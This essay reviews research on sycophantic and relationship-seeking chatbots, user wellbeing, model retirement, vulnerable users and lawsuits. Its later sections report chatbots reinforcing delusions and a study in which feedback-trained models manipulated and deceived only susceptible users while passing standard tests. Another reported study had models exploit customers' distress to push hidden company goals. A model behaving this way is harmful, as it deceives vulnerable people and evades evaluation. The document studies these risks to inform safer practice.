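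The woman with the coffee cart uses her chatbot for both kinds of task. She can tell whether an email to her milk supplier was clear by whether the right order arrives, so a complaint that the new model writes worse emails is credible enough for the developer to investigate. If she complains that its business advice is worse, the developer should first check whether her sums now include a wage.

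## Experiments on wellbeing and relationships over weeks

A developer can check right away whether a business plan includes a wage, but the benefits that attached users claim for a chatbot, such as company or relief from depression, would take weeks to show, as would the harms. After a month with a chatbot that praises every idea, the woman with the coffee cart might start to find her sister's questions tiresome, even if she enjoyed each chat. A developer can't detect such benefits or harms by asking users how they feel at the end of one chat.

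### Three weeks of agreement

Lujain Ibrahim, who led the study of retraining models to be warm, also led *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. In the main study, her team randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. People with an AI had twelve conversations, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. In every topic, the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery could do harm.

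All three AIs ran on GPT-4o, the model whose removal users had protested, and had the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version also had instructions to agree with users and support their views. Because language models tend to agree without being told to, the researchers ran each of the neutral version's replies through a second step that removed validating language. The challenging version questioned users' reasoning and offered counterarguments.

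Users of the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood after their sessions than users of the other two. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the AI kept no record of earlier conversations.

Yet they rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They seem to have enjoyed company less, though they spent about as much time with other people.

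The effect is small (d = 0.20), as if about one user in five had given a rating one point lower and the rest had not changed. If one person were picked at random from each group, the user of the sycophantic AI would be the less satisfied one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Ibrahim's team had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not as one of the study's four main outcomes. Three of those four did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups: how understood people felt by others, how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong, and whether they thought themselves better than average. The groups did differ significantly on the fourth. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic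 group (d = 0.19).

The researchers think that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in social satisfaction. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned which AI people used, not how understood they felt. They also tested whether flattery turned people against those they had quarrelled with. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more.

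A normal model update would probably have a smaller effect than this experiment, which compared an AI told to agree with users and an AI stripped of validation. Most everyday questions are also less risky than the experiment's 16 topics. But the effect could be larger over more than three weeks, or for someone who confides in a chatbot every night instead of four times a week.

### What the other groups show

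Users of the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than users of the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. In these conversations, disagreement seems to have reduced people's certainty more than agreement increased it.

The challenging version did not make people happier or unhappier over the three weeks, and the sycophantic group's emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of either other AI group. A developer who cuts flattery therefore cannot cite this study to promise that users will feel better. The study also provides no evidence that constant disagreement would help users more than neutrality.

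People without an AI completed only the first and last surveys, while the other groups also answered questions every week. The main result on social satisfaction compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral one, not with having no AI. Flattery could have made people's social lives less satisfying, neutral conversations could have made them more satisfying, or both. This ambiguity matters little to a developer choosing between two models, since both options include a chatbot. But a lonely user can't learn from the study whether she would be better off without a chatbot.

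### Why people choose the flattering version

The team's shorter studies help explain the appeal of the sycophantic AI. In one, 228 people said what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They valued emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In another, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral AI about a problem. They rated the sycophantic one higher on emotional support and reassurance, but not on practical advice.

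So the flattering AI gave people what they mainly hoped to get from friends. A third study of 592 people tested whether this affected how they thought about those friends. After one conversation with the flattering AI, people expected that getting a chosen confidant to understand them would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18), and they were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The study measured expectations, so it doesn't show whether the conversation with the friend went any worse.

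In the choice study, 500 people had three exchanges with each version and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

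None of these people had a history with any of the three versions, so loyalty and broken routines can't explain the result. Some protesters may likewise have preferred GPT-4o's flattery for its own sake. But 45.4% chose one of the other versions, so a developer can't assume that everyone wants to be flattered. Despite the shared instructions on tone, removing validation from the neutral replies may also have removed some sympathy. If so, some of the people who felt better understood were responding to warmth.

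Three exchanges give only a first impression. They are too few for someone to grow tired of praise or discover that the advice was bad.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it back

Users who beg for the return of a model want it, but they may not enjoy it, just as a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give him much pleasure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether wanting and liking also diverge with chatbots. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

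They used steering to set how strongly the AI, a Llama model, sought a relationship with the user. At the strongest setting it joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings and experiences, while at the weakest it was formal and distant. Half the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed British politics.

Flattery increased with relationship-seeking, though the two are different. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the most distant setting to 89% at the most relationship-seeking, but both settings were more extreme than any used in the trial.

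In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people gradually found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the distant ones more so. Averaged over the month, they rated the two kinds about equally helpful.

A test in the week of a launch could therefore exaggerate how much people will mind a cooler model in the long run. However, nobody in the trial switched versions, and someone who has spent a year with a warm model may take much longer than a newcomer to accept a cool one, or may never accept it.

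Wanting, by contrast, increased over the weeks. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. Their sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose by about 2 points a week in all groups. Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI.

After the last session, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Their pay was fixed, so staying earned them nothing extra for their time, but 44% stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. This suggests that politeness was not the whole reason, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random.

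For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking for the AI fell. The researchers call this a signal of dependency. They counted any rise and any fall, however slight, so the 23% figure does not mean that nearly a quarter of people became dependent. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking AI instead of a distant one.

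In the same trial, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the most distant version felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. People also liked the most relationship-seeking version less than a moderate one. The moderate version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, so a developer who tunes a model for appeal may increase attachment without meaning to.

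In Ibrahim's trial, people felt slightly more understood by the AI as time passed, while in Kirk's the feeling declined with every version, and fastest with the relationship-seeking ones. The studies used different models, and people in Kirk's trial talked to theirs more often, so they may have noticed repetition sooner, but neither study can resolve the disagreement.

After a month or less with a model, people can evidently be sad to lose it, even if they did not choose it and like it less than they did at first.

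### What the wellbeing scales measure

Researchers use "wellbeing" for several things that change at different speeds. Mood is how someone feels at the moment, so Kirk and colleagues measured it just before and after a conversation. Researchers measure loneliness by asking people how often they lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated. Questionnaires on depression and anxiety cover symptoms. Scales of emotional dependence concern the chatbot, as does Kirk and colleagues' question about sadness at parting. For social satisfaction, people rate their dealings with other people.

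The table compares how much some of these measures changed in randomised trials, including one by Zhao and colleagues in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants.

| Measure | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a chat | Relationship-seeking or distant AI | 2.5 points out of 100 better, shrinking over the month |
| Sadness at parting | Relationship-seeking or distant AI | 6 points out of 100 higher |
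| Depression, anxiety and general wellbeing | Relationship-seeking or distant AI, after four weeks | None (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Loneliness and social connection | Relationship-seeking or distant AI, after four weeks | Not significant (0.04 standard deviations) |
| Social satisfaction | Sycophantic or neutral AI, over three weeks | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Loneliness | Fourteen days or one day without AI | 0.10 standard deviations lower |

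The estimate for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing is unusually precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. A relationship-seeking manner is therefore unlikely to have done the average person much good or harm. People who discussed personal matters for the month ended up slightly worse on this measure than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The AI in this trial was not trained as a therapist, so the result provides little evidence about chatbots designed for treatment.

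Average wellbeing scores, like A/B tests, can miss a small group of badly affected people. If one user in fifty declined by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* identifies the same difficulty. An automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional engagement was rare and, even among heavy users of voice mode, concentrated in a small group.

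The two organisations also ran a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which shows how easily small differences can mislead. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

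OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's announcement of the results linked personal conversations to greater loneliness but lower dependence, and brief use of voice to better wellbeing. The revised paper reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. A developer who had redesigned its product around the announcement would have relied on differences that the revised paper does not support.

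The trial did not vary sycophancy. The engaging voice was its closest equivalent to a change of personality, and it made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes in every condition, but participants chose how much time they spent. To find out whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes, a study would have to assign the amount of use.

Zhao and colleagues had people stop using AI almost completely for fourteen days. These people saw others in person more often, by about 0.18 standard deviations, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of a chatbot. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely than the comparison group. In Ibrahim's study, flattery lowered satisfaction with other people but did not change the time spent with them. Perhaps having a chatbot affects how often people see others, while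 its manner affects how they feel about them. This is only a guess, because the two studies recruited different people for different purposes.

### Companion users over a year

Experiments lasting a few weeks can't show what happens to someone who has talked to the same companion for years, so researchers have had to observe people who chose one themselves. Yuan and colleagues used software to look for signs of distress in Reddit posts from before and after people started using Replika. They matched 1,984 Replika users with three groups of Reddit users who had been similar beforehand: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither.

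By one estimate, Replika users' language of loneliness increased by 63–106% compared with the other groups, but the absolute differences are much smaller. The share of posts that the software classed as lonely rose by about half a percentage point relative to each group, and the share it classed as suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

The before-and-after figures also suggest that language expressing loneliness hardly changed among Replika users but fell in all three comparison groups. Replika might have kept its users from recovering as others did, or those users might have been going through something harder. According to Aalto University, the 18 users of AI companions interviewed often said they had turned to one during grief, loneliness or the end of a relationship.

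Timing is another problem, because the researchers found their Replika users through forum posts from January 2023 onwards, and Luka removed erotic roleplay that February. Some of the distress may therefore be grief over the update instead of an effect of having a companion. Grief over the update would be a reason for a developer to avoid abrupt changes, whereas distress caused by having a companion would be a reason to reduce people's reliance on the product.

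The interviews make both accounts believable. Users valued a companion that was always available and never judged them, and some used it to practise difficult conversations. They also described relying on it too much and withdrawing from other people.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still be doing so a year later, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for much of this association. The indirect effects were tiny, around 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

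The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from company and turned to chatbots, rather than chatbot use making people withdrawn and unhappy. Heavier users were less likely to take the second survey. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can show what happened to the 63% who did not come back. They also had no record of how Character.AI changed its models during the year, so they couldn't compare users before and after a change in a model's personality.

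### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people already attached to a model to either keep or lose it. Yet this is the comparison a developer most needs when users say that retiring the model will harm them.

Most existing trials give people a chatbot rather than take one away. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for instance, assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games. Such trials can show whether a companion helps new users, but losing one is not simply the reverse of gaining one. Someone might get no measurable benefit from their first month with a chatbot and still be badly hurt when it disappears after two years, as the grief over Replika's update suggests.

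Zhao and colleagues did take AI away from participants, but they included only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using it, which would have excluded many of the most attached users. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants also knew they would get their assistants back. People who can manage two weeks without ChatGPT may react very differently to permanently losing a companion.

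Independent researchers can't easily do better, because only the developer controls who can use a model inside its product. Ethics committees would also hesitate to approve a study that might cause grief in people who are already struggling. Yuan and colleagues argue that even assigning people to use an AI companion is "neither practical nor ethical", although other teams have now done it.

The ethical objection is weaker when a developer has already decided to retire a model. Everyone will lose it anyway, so letting some volunteers keep it for longer leaves the rest no worse off. A staged withdrawal like this would also let researchers measure how the loss affects people over the following weeks, which Kirk and colleagues could not do because their data ended with the goodbye.

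The developer would also have enough people. A trial would need about 790 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the size Ibrahim's team found for social satisfaction. Even by the lowest estimate, 100,000 people a day were still choosing GPT-4o when OpenAI announced its retirement. If one in a hundred had volunteered, OpenAI would have had enough participants. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 3,100 people, which would still have been possible.

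Safeguards would make the results harder to interpret but not useless. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to stop a conversation and report harm, weekly educational material related to their conversations, and a long debriefing at the end. A trial with attached users would also need to let anyone who was doing badly return to the old model. The developer should still count those people in the group that lost it, since leaving them out would hide the harm the trial was meant to find.

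## Evidence about vulnerable users

A trial with 790 participants could show whether losing a model makes people slightly less satisfied, but it would provide almost no evidence about rare crises. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy) in a given week. At that rate, a trial of this size would more often than not include nobody with these signs.

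A bigger trial would not help if the developer looked only at averages. Suppose a flattering chatbot lifts a million people's mood by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, but leads a hundred others into a breakdown that lowers their mood by nine points each. The average still rises by almost 0.1, because the small gains of 90 people offset one person's breakdown. Few people would accept that exchange, so a developer has to count crises separately.

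### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three estimates. The table's last column applies them to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
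| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation and reviewed them with outside experts. After GPT-5's release, a team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's post does not give the sample's size or the method's error rate. OpenAI warns in the post that the figures may change materially, and the Pulitzer Center reports that the company has since said they "come with uncertainty".

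Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They said the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population. Most of them would show no sign of psychosis in any given week. But OpenAI's method may also have counted people who were well, such as a novelist writing a paranoid character's monologue.

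The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. As OpenAI points out, every society includes people in distress, and some of them will use a popular chatbot whatever its personality. Some may be better off for it. Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, said in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users is a lot of people, and that AI can also broaden access to support. OpenAI would have to compare similar users of GPT-4o and GPT-5 to learn whether flattery added to the number of users in distress, and it has published no such comparison.

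### Whether GPT-5 was safer

In a comparison by OpenAI, clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations judged that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o about psychosis and similar emergencies, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time.

These results are for the October version of GPT-5, not the August version that users protested against. On an automated test of more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, the October version met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time and the August version 27%. OpenAI designed the test to be hard, so the 27% score does not mean that the August version failed nearly three-quarters of distressed users. But the low score weakens any claim that people who wanted GPT-4o back that summer were rejecting a model already known to be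 safe.

Other evidence on the August version is mixed. OpenAI said it gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Researchers put psychotic statements to both models that month and found no statistically meaningful difference, according to co-author Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University (The Washington Times, 2026). By October, a team from Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A developer can therefore reasonably cite safety as a reason not to restore an old model, but only if it has tested the version of the replacement that users will get.

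### Cases in the press and in hospital records

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters could count only the cases they heard about, so the true number is almost certainly higher. But they had no comparison group, and some of these people might have had a crisis without a chatbot.

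Hospital records provide more systematic evidence. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched psychiatric notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. Among 215,712 patients, they found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off new ones in three previously healthy people.

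Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. A developer could not have protected these 17 by asking users whether they had ever been psychotic. Most of the 28 had some psychiatric history, however, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

The 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes link a psychosis to a chatbot over more than three years. They write that this "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI measured something different, the share of all users who show possible signs in a single week, whatever the cause. Clinicians record chatbot use only if they ask about it or the patient mentions it, so 28 is probably an undercount.

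Twenty-four of the cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This fits the suspicion that its flattery did harm, but those 23 months make up more than half of the period, so about 16 cases would have fallen in them if cases were spread evenly. ChatGPT also gained many users during that time, and doctors became more aware of the problem. GPT-5, not GPT-4o, was the default model for the last eight months, and ChatGPT appeared by name in the notes of only 15 of the 28 patients. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish a cause.

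Clinicians have not agreed on what to call these cases. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* summarises 97 responses from early 2026. Most experts rejected "AI psychosis" as a separate diagnosis but took the concerns behind it seriously.

### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Adam, a California teenager, had died by suicide that April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had periodically suggested a crisis hotline to him but had also discouraged him from telling his family. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That admission is evidence about the product, whatever a court decides about Adam's death.

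Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits that November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. The suits alleged wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence, and claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions, including people with no earlier mental health problems. In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia sued in September.

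On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

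Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that the new version is not clearly safer, and Common Sense Media has said that some of its protections do not work as intended.

A complaint presents one side's case, so it quotes the worst exchanges. The states are also suing under consumer protection laws, so they might win by proving that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, without proving that flattery caused any particular crisis. The suits may be most useful to a developer weighing a protest if they bring out complete chat logs and internal test results.

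### People who say the old model helped

Users who credit a chatbot with helping them cope with trauma, autism or isolation can be as vulnerable as the people in the lawsuits. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that years ago, distraught Replika users said they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

The accounts of relief have the same weaknesses as other protest posts, but the press reports of crises share many of them. A developer that treats 50 accounts of crises as a warning therefore should not dismiss hundreds of accounts of relief as anecdotes.

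The developer should also ask what had helped these users, much of which may have had nothing to do with flattery. An autistic man might use a chatbot to rehearse a phone call to his landlord. He needs it to be patient, literal and predictable. A franker model can be all three, but any sudden update will make it less predictable. A woman whose family blames her for a relative's violence may need to hear that it was not her fault. Saying so is not sycophancy, and a model that stayed neutral to avoid flattering her would be over-corrected. The developer could ask people like these to try the new model on the conversations they valued, and fix what is missing.

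Many vulnerable users also have few alternatives to chatbots. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) describes stretched mental health services and reports a concern that blocking chatbots from anyone in distress could push some people towards more harm. Laura Vowels, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton, compared such a ban to the prohibition of alcohol and predicted that companies would relabel their products as "wellness" apps. But the article also cites a Polish study of 29 chatbots, none of which responded adequately to simulated mental health emergencies.

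### Taking a chatbot away

Clinical writing on withdrawal is recent and mostly descriptive. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review from September 2026, found studies reporting distress, isolation and grief after companies shut down AI companions, wiped their memories or added content filters. The review calls its synthesis exploratory.

*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support may be an expected response, and a matter of consumer protection as well as health. It warns that in rare cases, such as delusional attachment to the chatbot, stopping use may pose a more extreme risk. Removing an old model may therefore be most dangerous for the people whom the model harms most.

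But continued access can also be dangerous for someone who is acutely psychotic. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. They suggest exploring with such patients a plan to limit their chatbot access while they are acutely ill.

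The two recommendations are compatible because a clinician who agrees on a limit with a patient knows the patient's condition and can watch what happens next, while a company that retires a model on a fixed date removes it from everyone, including people it knows nothing about. No published study appears to have tested whether gradual withdrawal is safer than sudden withdrawal, or how long a gradual withdrawal should take.

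When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it could have gathered some evidence by comparing signs of distress among the model's regular users before and after 13 February with those among similar subscribers who already used GPT-5.2. But this data would have had a serious gap, because ChatGPT's logs contain signs of harm from the old model but would miss users who cancelled in despair. OpenAI would also have needed to follow up with people who had left.

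### How many users a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model lowers the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.05%. That is a fall of more than a quarter, or 160,000 people a week at ChatGPT's size. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, the number of users needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

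The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% if the models are alike, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The test therefore needs about 235,000 users per group. The developer would expect around 165 cases with the old model and 118 with the new one.

No university could run a trial that large, but the two groups together would make up only 0.06% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The developer could also study people at higher risk. If the shares were ten times as high among heavily attached users, at 0.7% and 0.5%, about 23,000 people per group would be enough. Detecting a change in a rarer outcome would take far more people, about 4.7 million per group if hospital admissions fell from 1 in 100,000 users to 1 in 200,000.

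The calculation assumes the developer can tell exactly who shows signs, but in practice the developer would rely on software that makes mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). If 700 of a million users have signs of psychosis or mania, the detector catches 630 and misses 70. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, which is 9,993 people. Only 630 of the 10,623 people it flagged, or about 6%, have signs of either condition.

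OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. Better specificity helps a great deal. If the detector cleared 99.9% of healthy users, 39% of its alarms would be correct.

False alarms also make the comparison much harder. With the 99% detector, the share of users flagged would fall only from 1.062% to 1.044%, because nearly all the alarms in both groups are false. To detect that drop, the developer would need about 5.2 million users per group, 22 times as many as before. If it found no difference with 235,000 users per group, it would learn almost nothing about safety.

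An alarm that is wrong 94 times in 100 can still be useful if the response to it doesn't harm people who are well. A slightly more careful reply is probably acceptable. Switching the user to another model mid-conversation is harder to justify, as the complaints about OpenAI's router showed, and calling the police on such weak evidence would be reckless.

### A model that flatters only the susceptible

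A comparison of average replies can also miss harm if the model behaves badly only with certain people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, violence or theft.

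When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model soon learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not reveal the problem. Mixing safety examples into the training improved such scores but did little to stop the harmful replies. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a test about booking tickets, the model trained on filtered data stopped claiming that a failed booking had succeeded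 and instead tried to talk the customer out of travelling.

No real people took part in the study. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, but the result held when Williams and colleagues removed those hints. The study shows that training on users' approval can produce harm targeted at susceptible users, but it does not show that any company's chatbot has learned to do this.

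In April 2025, five months after the paper, OpenAI released an update trained partly on such ratings. The updated model flattered so many people that it was easier to catch than a model that flattered only one user in fifty would be. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 real conversations with Claude, and the potential for harm generally rose with the user's vulnerability. Vulnerable people may ask riskier questions, so this does not prove that Claude had learned to target anyone.

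*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., November 2026) tested whether a company's hidden instructions could make models exploit vulnerable customers. In one example, an airline customer says that money is very tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's goal. Because the models were following an instruction rather than a habit learned from ratings, the study provides no evidence about ordinary flattery.

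A developer facing a protest could still use Jiang and colleagues' method, though. They wrote messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" and "I feel calm about this and can take my time". The developer could add each sentence to the coffee-cart message and see whether the old model was more likely to fail to mention the missing wage when the woman said she was anxious. If it was, some of the most distressed protesters may be the people it had served worst. They would deserve more care in the transition, but their distress would be a poor reason to bring the model back.

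### Who should see the data

Every method of looking for rare crises among real users involves examining private conversations. Until 2025, OpenAI searched chats for problems such as fraud and foreign influence but not for psychological distress. It now looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents if a child indicates plans to harm themselves. It has also introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time.

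If OpenAI ran the 99% detector on 800 million users, it would flag about 8.5 million people, some 8 million of them wrongly. Staff could not read all those conversations and should not try. Clinicians could instead review a random sample of 2,000 flagged users to estimate what share of the flags are correct, to within about one percentage point. Finding the cases the detector misses is much harder. Reviewers would have to read the chats of about 14,000 unflagged users to find one, which may be one reason nobody can say how far OpenAI's estimates fall short.

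Software can reduce the intrusion. The model that Sharma and colleagues used also summarised groups of similar conversations, and nobody viewed a user's data without permission. But readers cannot check the summaries against the chats, so they have to trust them.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot they know monitors them for distress, or switch to one that doesn't. The developer would then count fewer crises even though nobody was doing better. The developer should therefore tell users plainly what it looks for, who can read their messages and what happens when a message is flagged.

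Product teams need only totals for each model. Staff with a target for daily users should not have a list of the people most dependent on the chatbot, since it could help them keep those people hooked. A small clinical team could review samples with names removed, under a duty of confidentiality. Outside auditors need enough access to check the error rates, because a developer facing lawsuits has reason to prefer low estimates. Futurism has questioned OpenAI's reliance on its own benchmarks.

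Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. If patients agreed to share the logs with their own clinicians, researchers could see what the chatbot wrote, whether symptoms came before or after it, and what happened when the model changed. These studies would miss people who are not in treatment, but they would not require a company to search strangers' conversations.
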